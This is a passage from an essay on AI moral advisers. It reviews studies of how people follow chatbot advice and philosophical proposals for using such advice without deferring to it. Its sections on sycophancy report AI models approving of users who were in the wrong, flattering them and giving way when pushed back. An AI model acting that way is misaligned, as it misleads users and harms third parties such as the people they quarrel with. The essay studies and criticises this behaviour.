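A high rate of following advice would be welcome if people followed only good advice. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants straight after the conversation how concrete, safe and valuable the advice seemed. None of these ratings predicted who followed the advice once the researchers controlled for how firmly people intended to follow it. Quality may still have mattered, because a good impression may have produced the intention. People were more likely to act on surprising advice. They were also more likely to act on advice from a chatbot that had flattered them, although the researchers found this only in an exploratory analysis, and their overall measure of excessive agreement did not predict whether people acted on the advice.

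The researchers also found it hard to judge how good the advice was. To train a filter for harmful replies, they asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade sample answers. The professionals' agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the topic, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After a manual review, the researchers judged that 0.09% of the chatbot's replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The advice was therefore mostly safe, but that does not show it was useful.

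The advice does not seem to have made people happier. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported a greater improvement than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something follow advice more often and would have felt better anyway.

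Well-being is an odd standard for judging advice like the daughter's. She might do the right thing and feel guilty for months, and a questionnaire about her mood would not show how her father was doing.

An earlier experiment more clearly separates the influence of AI advice from its quality. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed people one of these statements and asked for their own judgement. The study had 767 participants, according to a summary by bidt, a German research institute. Their judgements tended to move towards the statement they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, so if the question has a right answer, some of them moved away from it.

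The dilemma is artificial, and people who have never thought about it may be easy to sway. A daughter who has looked after her father for years should be harder to sway on a decision about him. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since then, but that matters less for the finding that its advice influenced people, because any adviser that gives different users opposite answers could influence them in the same way.

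*Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment, published the same year by Landes and colleagues, that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad, so they were evidently paying some attention to the reasons rather than simply deferring. This fits with Krügel's result if people can recognise a poor argument but have more trouble with a decent argument for the wrong conclusion. The persuasion experiments with professional debaters also suggest this, since participants were hardly better at resisting inaccurate claims than accurate ones.

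Other researchers have asked people to rate moral advice without acting on it. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced.

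The study can't show whether GPT-4o is a better moral adviser than a professional ethicist or whether the raters could not tell which advice was better. There was no answer key, so the word "perceived" in its title is accurate. Style may explain part of the preference. In a study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, described in The Psychologist, 286 people compared ten pairs of moral explanations and judged the AI's to be more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than the human ones. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the preference to the way the AI writes and notes that undergraduates wrote the human explanations. Appiah is a much stronger writer to compare with the AI, but he writes for newspaper readers, who may enjoy digressions that a rater with 50 dilemmas to read might not.

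In *When AI Gives Advice*, a 2025 paper, 210 experts compared AI advice on well-being with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the AI advice higher overall and thought it was warmer and more effective. GPT-4o also scored better than its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy matters here because a flattering adviser may only repeat the user's own opinion and make her more confident in it. The daughter may already half believe that her brother is selfish for leaving their father's care to her. If the adviser agrees after hearing only her side, she may feel that an impartial judge has confirmed her view.

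Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. For general advice requests, the models approved 47% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that every one of these writers was at fault, but on average the models answered that 51% of them were not.

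Such approval is weak evidence that someone is in the right. Suppose the daughter thinks it equally likely that she is right or wrong about her brother, and that her adviser approves of 51% of people who are in the wrong. Even if it approved of everyone who was in the right, its approval should raise her confidence only from 50% to about 66% (1 ÷ 1.51). Its disapproval would be much stronger evidence, since an adviser like this one rarely criticises people who have done nothing wrong. This calculation assumes that the forum's vote is correct, which it may not always be. Cheng and colleagues note that the human answers probably reflect American norms.

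They then ran two experiments on how the flattery affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined being in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that matched the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to approve of users' actions and another not to.

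On a scale from 1 to 7, people who received flattering replies rated themselves more in the right, by about two points in the imagined quarrels and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.49 in the real ones. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or how things might look to them, which may partly explain this.

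These results bear more directly on the daughter's situation than the trial's do, because the bad advice harms someone other than the person who asked for it. However, the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. They also compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the franker one making people doubt themselves, which would be a good thing if they had been in the wrong.

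Participants thought the flattering replies were better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's claim about dependence is based on this stated willingness, since the researchers did not follow anyone long enough to see a habit form. Still, a company that trains its models on users' ratings has reason to worry, because those ratings may reward flattery. *Science* published the work in March 2026, and HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quotes Myra Cheng as saying that AI advice does not, by default, tell people they are wrong.

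Newer models may do better. In its spring 2026 sample, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It then trained Claude on invented conversations about relationships. The next model, Opus 4.7, flattered users about half as often as its predecessor in a test that started from real conversations where earlier models had flattered the user. Anthropic used its own models as graders and can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

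In the same sample, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of those in which the user didn't. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep judging for herself by arguing with the AI. If the daughter objects to the adviser's verdict and it comes round to her view, she may think her argument has passed a test, even though the adviser may have changed its answer only because she objected. A perfect adviser would change its answer when, and only when, she gave it a good reason, but with a current chatbot she can't easily tell whether that is why the answer changed.

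### Influence that people do not notice

According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment said that the chatbot's statement had not influenced their answer. Many of them may have been right, since people who already agreed with the statement had no reason to change their answer. But answers shifted overall, so some of the 80% were wrong.

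This is a different problem from deference. On Howell's definition, a daughter who had deferred would drop her belief if the adviser reversed its verdict. A daughter who has forgotten, or never noticed, that the idea came from the adviser will keep it, though she may not understand why it is true. In one way she is worse off than someone who defers openly. If it turned out that a care-home company had paid for the adviser, someone who knew she had taken its word would know which beliefs to reconsider, but this daughter wouldn't, because she thinks she reached the view by herself.

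Telling people that the adviser is a machine doesn't solve this, because participants who knew were still influenced. Leaving the final decision to a human doesn't solve it either. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a talk by Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" and reported that users exploit a bot's failures when they could correct them. A doctor's ability to override her diagnostic system helps patients only if she notices its mistakes and wants to correct them.

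### Handing over beliefs, values and actions

Experiments show what people do when a researcher gives them a chatbot and a topic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often AI disempowers people who use it unprompted. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

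A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such distortion. Another Claude model read each relevant conversation and rated it from "none" to "severe". For example, a conversation counts as mild if the user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values, and as severe if she says she trusts only its ethical guidance. Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, gives approximate rates in its summary.

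| What the AI might distort | What this could look like for the daughter | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms, on her word alone, that her brother only wants the house | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | She asks whether she is a bad daughter and accepts its verdict | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | She sends her brother an angry message that it wrote for her | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

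Severe cases are rare, but these rates cover all conversations, including the many about software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. Handing over actions was the rarest of the three in its severe form but the most common in its milder forms. Many people seem willing to let an AI write a difficult message or tell them what to do next, but few seem to let it make most of their decisions.

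Users actively sought Claude's judgement, asking "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and usually accepted the answer. They objected to verdicts about right and wrong even less often than to instructions about what to do. Yet very few told Claude outright that it knew better than they did. Severe cases of treating Claude as an authority appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, and some of these were role-play, including a number in which the AI was supposed to be the servant. People can evidently hand over a judgement without having a view on whether the adviser is wiser. Under Bostrom's principle, by contrast, they should defer because they know the adviser is wiser.

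Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received better ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had already acted or made judgements against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't realise the belief was false.

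In the main sample, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and that they had taken actions they regretted in about 1 in 5,600. They found no clear case of a user adopting value judgements that were not her own. They rightly don't conclude that this never happens, because a person who had absorbed the adviser's values would judge her choices by those values and see nothing to complain about.

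The method has other limits. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user asked her sister the next day or threw the draft away. The users all chose Claude and may differ from other people. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Among conversations that users rated, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether this happened because the models changed, the users changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating changed.

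Their definition also rests on the view that people must discover their values for themselves, so an adviser that replaces a user's value judgement with its own risks disempowering her, even if its advice is well meant. Suppose the adviser persuades the daughter, who had always put safety first, that a competent adult's choice of where to live deserves respect. If there are correct answers about values, her new view may be better than her old one. But the standard in *Who's in Charge?* is whether the new judgement is really hers. The researchers do say that deference is not harmful in itself, and give the example of children who defer to their parents.

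This leads to a disagreement about good advice with Cheng and colleagues, who complain that chatbots won't tell people they are in the wrong. When Sharma and colleagues graded possible replies to users who had asked for a moral verdict, they counted a direct answer as disempowering and preferred a reply that sent users back to their own values. If the daughter asks whether she treated her brother unfairly, and she did, a frank "yes" would meet Cheng's standard but not Sharma's. An adviser might satisfy both by asking her how the quarrel looked to her brother, which would often be enough to make her see that she was unfair. When it wasn't, the adviser would have to choose between telling her the truth, as her brother would probably prefer, and leaving her to work it out.

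Whether people still judge for themselves is the hardest thing to learn from these studies. In Anthropic's 2026 sample, 22% of those who asked for guidance mentioned also consulting friends, family, professionals or other sources. The real share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to mention this to a chatbot. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise.

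Researchers could study deference more directly with an experiment based on Howell's definition. They would give people advice on a minor decision, wait a few weeks, and then tell them that the adviser now recommends something else, without saying why. People who then changed their minds would have been deferring, while those who asked for the new reasons, or could defend the original advice without mentioning its source, would have come to hold the view themselves.

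## Taking advice without deferring

In 2024, Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku proposed a principle for people who want to use an adviser without deferring to it. They think people who follow the principle could avoid mistakes with a perfect adviser's help and still exercise practical wisdom. Other philosophers would rather change the adviser so that it applies the user's own values or asks questions instead of giving answers.

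### Fulfilment, deference and heed

Tsai and Ku start from Eisikovits and Feldman's worry that AI will deprive people of practice in judging. Behind it they find what they call the principle of epistemic fulfilment, which condenses a short argument:

1. Exercising reason, the distinctive human function, is necessary for human flourishing.
2. People should pursue and prioritise whatever is necessary for flourishing.
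3. People should therefore exercise their rational capacity as much as possible.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. Sleep is also necessary for flourishing, but nobody should sleep as much as possible. If people only need to exercise their reason enough, the daughter could defer about her father and get enough practice from other decisions. Tsai and Ku themselves point out that people defer to doctors and scientists every day, apparently without losing their practical wisdom.

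Eisikovits and Feldman's critic relies instead on Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference. Tsai and Ku think this principle is also about flourishing, because it is meant to spare people the suffering that human mistakes cause. Eisikovits and Feldman give the critic two replies, one about the value of judging and one about the spread of the loss. Tsai and Ku object that both replies only restate the principle of fulfilment and do not show what is wrong with preventing harm. This objection is a little unfair to the second reply, which is also about harm, but that reply fails anyway if the adviser is perfect.

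Tsai and Ku see the conflict as one between Aristotelian ethics, which values the exercise of virtue, and utilitarianism, which values good results. Philosophers may never settle it, and people have to make decisions in the meantime. They therefore propose the principle of epistemic heed, which is meant to satisfy both sides. Under this principle, people should exercise their reason "as much as possible" and heed a perfect superintelligence "whenever possible". To heed advice is to pay careful attention to it while still making one's own decision.

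In practice, the daughter would:

1. judge for herself what her father should do
2. find out what the adviser thinks, and understand its reasoning and the data behind it
3. compare the two judgements, bearing in mind that the adviser has more information, calculates better and lacks human biases
4. decide in the light of both, leaning towards the adviser when it is evidently superior.

Tsai and Ku offer these steps as a suggestion, not a fixed procedure. They regard heeding as a skill, so a person who does it well is already using practical reason.

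They also draw on the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who distinguishes firsthand knowledge, which people reach by using their own reason, from secondhand knowledge, which they get by trusting someone else. If a radiologist tells the daughter that her father's wrist is broken, her knowledge is secondhand, and she loses nothing by that. Sosa thinks many financial, legal and medical questions call only for information, so deference can answer them fully, but that deeper choices require people to be guided by reasons they grasp themselves. He allows for secondhand knowledge, even about values, but wants people to embrace the firsthand kind.

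### Walking when you could drive

A defender of deference may object that if the adviser's verdict is correct, the daughter wastes effort by thinking it through, since her thinking can't make it more correct. Tsai and Ku reply that the point of deferring was not to save effort. Someone who wants to prevent harm would accept a great deal of mental work if correct judgements required it, and someone who wants people to flourish can accept that work for the sake of flourishing. They compare heeding to walking or running somewhere for one's health when a car would be faster.

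The comparison explains why heeding is worth the time. But people who walk somewhere for their health still get there. If the daughter's father had broken his hip, she would drive him to hospital, however much good a walk might do her. Heeding is like a healthy walk only if it leads to the right decision, and it may not if she still disagrees with the adviser at the end.

### When the daughter still disagrees

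Suppose she follows the procedure. Before consulting the adviser, she writes down that her father should go home, with a carer visiting morning and evening and an alarm to wear round his neck. He has always said he wants to die in his own house, and she thinks the extra help will make him less frightened at night.

The adviser recommends the move. It explains that he would probably leave the alarm beside his bed, and that two half-hour visits would leave him alone for 23 hours a day. He is frightened at night because he is alone, and a carer at breakfast won't change that. The adviser grants that his wish to live at home matters a great deal, but concludes that the fear and the danger matter more.

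The daughter compares this with what she wrote. She was wrong about the alarm, and she hadn't thought about the 23 hours. But she still believes his wish should outweigh everything else. She asks the adviser to explain again, understands every step, and remains unconvinced.

If she now presses her father to move, she defers in action, going against her own judgement because she knows that the adviser judges better, even if she can't bring herself to share its belief. If she helps him go home, the decision will be her own, but she will be choosing what she knows is probably a mistake, and he will suffer for it. Tsai and Ku's last step is to lean towards the adviser when it is evidently superior, which a perfect adviser always is. "Heeding" the adviser then means doing what it recommends rather than only paying attention to it.

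Their argument for the principle has a similar gap. They say a perfect superintelligence can offer people a guarantee against error, which is more than Bostrom claimed. But the guarantee covers only those who follow the advice. The daughter listened carefully to the advice but then rejected it, so her listening did not make her father any safer.

The problem may not arise often. Suppose the daughter takes 100 hard decisions to the adviser, and it is right every time. She agrees with it from the start in 60 cases, comes to agree in another 30 once she hears its reasons, and remains unconvinced in 10. In 90 cases, then, she gets the right answer and holds it for reasons of her own, as Tsai and Ku promise. Someone who always deferred would also have been right in those 90, but without judging any of them for herself. The daughter has to choose between deferring and being wrong only in the other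 10. However, those 10 may include some of the most important decisions, since people can be especially stubborn about their loved ones.

Tsai and Ku could reply that heeding is worthwhile even if the daughter defers in the end. They think people can learn from disagreeing with the adviser by looking for what led them astray. The daughter now knows more about her father's nights and exactly which step of the argument she can't accept. This is a good reply, but a defender of deference can agree with it. Even Grundmann, who thinks an expert's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons, could let her study the case as long as she liked if she accepted the verdict. Heeding is then a form of deference that also gives her practice in judgement. That may be the best way to use a perfect adviser, but the daughter would no longer be making every decision herself.

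Another reply is that fulfilment and deference govern different decisions. Following Sosa, one might have the daughter defer about how often men like her father fall but judge for herself how much his wish matters. But this gives her the final word on the question she gets wrong. Because her belief about it is false, she can't know the answer firsthand, and for now she can only know it secondhand.

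It seems better to divide decisions according to who would suffer from a mistake, as Enoch's argument suggests. The father could then follow his own judgement about his life, while his daughter would have less claim to follow her judgement about it. But this division depends on what people owe one another. The value of exercising one's reason doesn't explain it, because the daughter exercises her reason just as much in deciding about her father as he does in deciding about himself.

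### Reasons that nobody can follow

To heed advice, people have to understand the reasons for it. But Tsai and Ku say that a superintelligence would be superior partly because it could process huge amounts of data and calculate intricate probabilities. Reasons that depend on such data and calculations may be the hardest for people to follow.

Suppose the adviser recommends one care home over another that looks just as good. It bases its forecast on a pattern in thousands of small facts about the residents, staff and buildings, and no human concept fits that pattern. The daughter can't grasp it, but she can check whether earlier forecasts like this one came true. She would then be deferring about the facts, which few people object to.

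She would have more difficulty if the adviser's reasons concerned what matters and she couldn't understand them, like the ants in Conitzer's memoirs who had no concept of infectious disease. She would have nothing to compare with her own judgement. Tsai and Ku ask people to exercise their reason only as much as possible, so she could satisfy their principle while reasoning very little. In practice, heeding the adviser would then be almost the same as deferring to it on the questions where a superintelligence was furthest ahead of people.

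The adviser could give the daughter a simplified explanation that is still true and useful, as when a parent tells a small child that sweets make holes in teeth. But she might mistake the simplified reasons for the real ones and apply them to her aunt, whose case is different. A good adviser would warn her about this, though she would have to take the warning on trust too.

### Responsibility as a reason to keep judging

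Yang, writing in a student philosophy journal in 2026, accepts Tsai and Ku's principle and argues that people will have good reason to follow it. Aristotle holds people responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Yang thinks an advanced machine might act voluntarily, because it could weigh its options and revise its plans. But without feelings, it couldn't fully understand the moral importance of what it did. A firefighting robot might put a high value on saving lives without knowing what it is like to have a family waiting at home. Punishing it would make as little sense as kicking a rock that rolled downhill and injured someone.

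If machines can't bear responsibility, the people who use them remain responsible, and Yang concludes that these people will stay involved in making decisions. He considers an objection based on the philosopher Albert Borgmann's example of someone who comes home tired and knows that a walk would refresh him, but watches television with a beer instead. The objection is that people might likewise accept a machine's advice because it is easy. Yang replies that more is at stake in moral decisions.

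This conclusion does not follow. A responsible person has a reason to get the decision right, so if someone else judges better, that can be a reason to defer. The member of parliament in Enoch's example should listen to her colleague because she is responsible for her vote on the war. Responsibility also does not guarantee attention. The Polish endoscopists were responsible for their patients, yet after getting used to AI they found fewer growths when working without it. Fear of blame could even make people defer more, since "I followed the best advice available" is a good excuse. The argument also would not apply to a machine that had feelings.

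Yang also argues that a machine would have to be almost perfect before people could let it decide alone, because complicated moral questions require several judgements. A machine that gets each one right 95% of the time will get five in a row right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and ten in a row just under 60%. But people's errors accumulate too. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get five in a row right only 59% of the time, and ten in a row 35%. The calculation is a good reason to check a machine's work at each stage, but not to leave the decision to a less reliable human.

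### An adviser that applies the user's own values

Tsai and Ku ask people to change how they use an adviser that gives verdicts. Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser that would also give verdicts, but would base them on the user's own values. They describe someone who wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the rubbish in a particular bin. The adviser could find out and tell her where to throw it.

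The adviser could ask her what she thinks is right in various situations, work out rules that fit her answers, and rank her options by how well they match those rules. It could also take other people's values into account, for example by reminding her that her partner is vegetarian when she books a restaurant. Moral experts would set basic limits, so that nobody could get advice on killing or stealing. They could also write ready-made versions, such as one for Catholics who want to follow the Church's teaching but don't always know what it requires.

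Each verdict would have the form "If these are your values, you should do this". A user who accepted a verdict without seeing how it followed from her values would still be deferring, though not about the values themselves. Giubilini and Savulescu expect the user to object sometimes. If she wants to do as much good as possible and the adviser tells her to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third, or realise that she doesn't accept such a demanding principle after all. They hope she will adjust her principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

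Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that this leaves the user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject each result, which she can do without understanding it. They also think she would be unlikely to question her values once a machine she considered reliable was working from them. Landes and colleagues add that when the advice conflicts with her values, she must either defer to it or refuse it. The donation example shows that she could also learn from the conflict, but the adviser would not require her to.

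She may also find it hard to tell the adviser what her values are. Giubilini and other researchers later made this criticism in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), which points out that people's values often change and that people don't always recognise the values they hold. The daughter might tell her adviser that safety comes first, then see her father's face when she mentions a care home and realise that she doesn't believe it. An adviser working from her earlier answer would give her consistent advice based on a value she had given up.

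### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant modelled on Socrates, who questioned people about their opinions and compared himself to a midwife helping them give birth to their own knowledge. The user always suggests an answer first. The assistant then tests it with questions, and the user makes the final decision. If the daughter said that her father should move, the assistant might help her in several ways:

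- **Facts.** It might ask what evidence she has that he would be safer in a home, and tell her if the evidence is against her.
- **Concepts.** It might ask what she means by "safe", and whether a lonely man who never falls is safe.
- **Logic.** It might point out that she defended her aunt's right to refuse an operation, and ask why her father has less right to refuse a move.
- **Ethical debate.** It might describe how philosophers have argued about such cases, and tell her if her view differs sharply from common opinion or the law.
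- **Her own condition.** It might mention that she has slept for four hours and suggest that she wait until morning.
- **Action.** Once she had decided, it might advise her on how to carry out the decision.

Lara and Deckers mention earlier software of this kind. One program was about Dax Cowart, who had been badly burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop the painful treatment imposed on him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time it asked users whether to grant his request, then gave them information and points of view that might make them reconsider. A student could finish the program without hearing the "right" answer but with a much better idea of why people disagreed.

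Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic design. They distinguish "authority machines", whose advice people are meant to follow, from "inspiration machines", which help people make up their own minds. They observe that the difference is not only grammatical. An assistant that asks "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" has more or less told the user what to order, while a plain statement can prompt thought if the user treats it as something to argue with. So a good deal depends on the user, and an exhausted daughter who wants someone to tell her what to do may hear every question as a hint.

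Defenders of Socratic questioning care more about making people better judges than about improving particular decisions. Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI must strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves if it is to improve them morally more effectively than human teachers do. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to become more intelligent by using it. A daughter who makes excellent decisions with her adviser may be no wiser when she decides without it. Researchers could use the same before-and-after test that would detect deskilling to find out whether a Socratic assistant does any better.

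### Keeping AI to the facts

The Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* takes a stricter view, though it sets out a strong case for deferring to AI. People care more about one identifiable victim than about many distant ones, and they often fail to live by their own standards. Forecasters and engineers get better results by relying on records of similar cases than by trusting their impressions. If an AI could correct moral judgement in the same way, refusing its help might seem negligent.

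The essay's reply draws on an idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. Smith thought people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. They get better at this by repeatedly stepping outside their own point of view. If they ask an AI for the verdict instead, they skip the practice that teaches them to judge. The essayist is happy to let AI explain to his young children why the sea is salty. But when one asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the essayist wants to answer himself, because he and the child both learn from the attempt, even if it is clumsy.

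Smith's idea gives an assistant more reason to ask questions than to stay silent about morality. If the daughter is angry with her brother, an assistant could ask how their quarrel would look to someone who loved them both. She would still have to imagine the answer, so the assistant would be prompting the exercise that Smith valued. Her situation also differs from the toy example, where the child is there partly to learn and a poor explanation does little harm, because her father isn't there to help her develop.

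Yang suggests a less strict division of labour. A hospital committee deciding who should receive an organ could let AI collect the medical data, estimate each patient's chances and find similar cases. The members would then have more time to discuss how to weigh the length of a patient's life against its quality. This is sensible if the committee weighs them well. But if a perfect adviser would weigh them better, the patients have a reason to want its opinion on this too.

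### What each design costs

The proposals give up different things to preserve the user's judgement.

| How people use the adviser | Accuracy | Time | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heeding its verdict | No loss if they follow it whenever they still disagree | They must judge the case, then study the adviser's reasons | It may persuade them with reasons that are simplified or false |
| Letting it apply their values | Good only if their values are good and it has understood them | Little, once it knows their values | It may misdescribe their values or gradually change them |
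| Letting it question them | They may end up consistent but wrong | A long conversation for each decision | Its choice of questions may favour one answer |
| Asking it only for facts | They get no help with weighing or values | They must do all the moral thinking | Its choice of facts may favour one answer |

Socratic questioning takes time that people may not have. If the hospital wants the father's bed by noon, the daughter can't spend the morning defining safety. Landes and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find it exhausting, or even infuriating, to have their inconsistencies pointed out. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred chatbots that told them they were right, so a Socratic assistant might lose many users to a more agreeable competitor.

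Hidden influence is the hardest drawback to measure. Giubilini and Savulescu want an adviser that uses people's own values but also suggests other values and uses stories and games to encourage empathy. They say that ideally it would be a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader". Someone who thinks the adviser is only applying her values might not notice when it starts to change them.

A Socratic assistant can't be completely neutral either. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent it from favouring particular values or ethical theories, but they also want it to press people to base their judgements on one ultimate criterion. Many thoughtful people believe there are several basic duties with no single criterion behind them, and the assistant would keep treating this view as a fault in their reasoning. Lara and Deckers also argue that someone who denies that consistency is good makes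 no logical error. If so, an assistant that demands consistency already favours a value, and users should know this even though the value may be an excellent one.

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, propose using several AI interlocutors instead of one, which could make hidden influence easier to detect. If one assistant kept asking the daughter about falls and another kept asking about loneliness, she would notice that each had its own priorities. But consulting several would take her more time, and comparing them wouldn't reveal a bias they all shared.

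A Socratic assistant that declines to give a verdict can reduce accuracy only if it has an answer to withhold. Lara and Deckers doubt that any computer could make a real moral judgement, because they think this requires emotional sensitivity. If they are right, people lose no accuracy when the assistant declines. But their view amounts to denying that a perfect adviser is possible, so it doesn't show how to use one.

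Suppose instead that the assistant is a perfect adviser and has concluded that the father should move. It questions the daughter all evening, and she still thinks that he should go home. She doesn't have to choose between deferring and probably making a mistake, but only because she doesn't know that the assistant disagrees with her. Her father is in just as much danger as he would be if she knew. She could ask the assistant what it thinks. If it refused to say, she might try to guess from its questions, which would be a worse guide than a plain answer. If it told her, she would benefit from having thought about the question first, but she would still have to decide whether to follow its advice.
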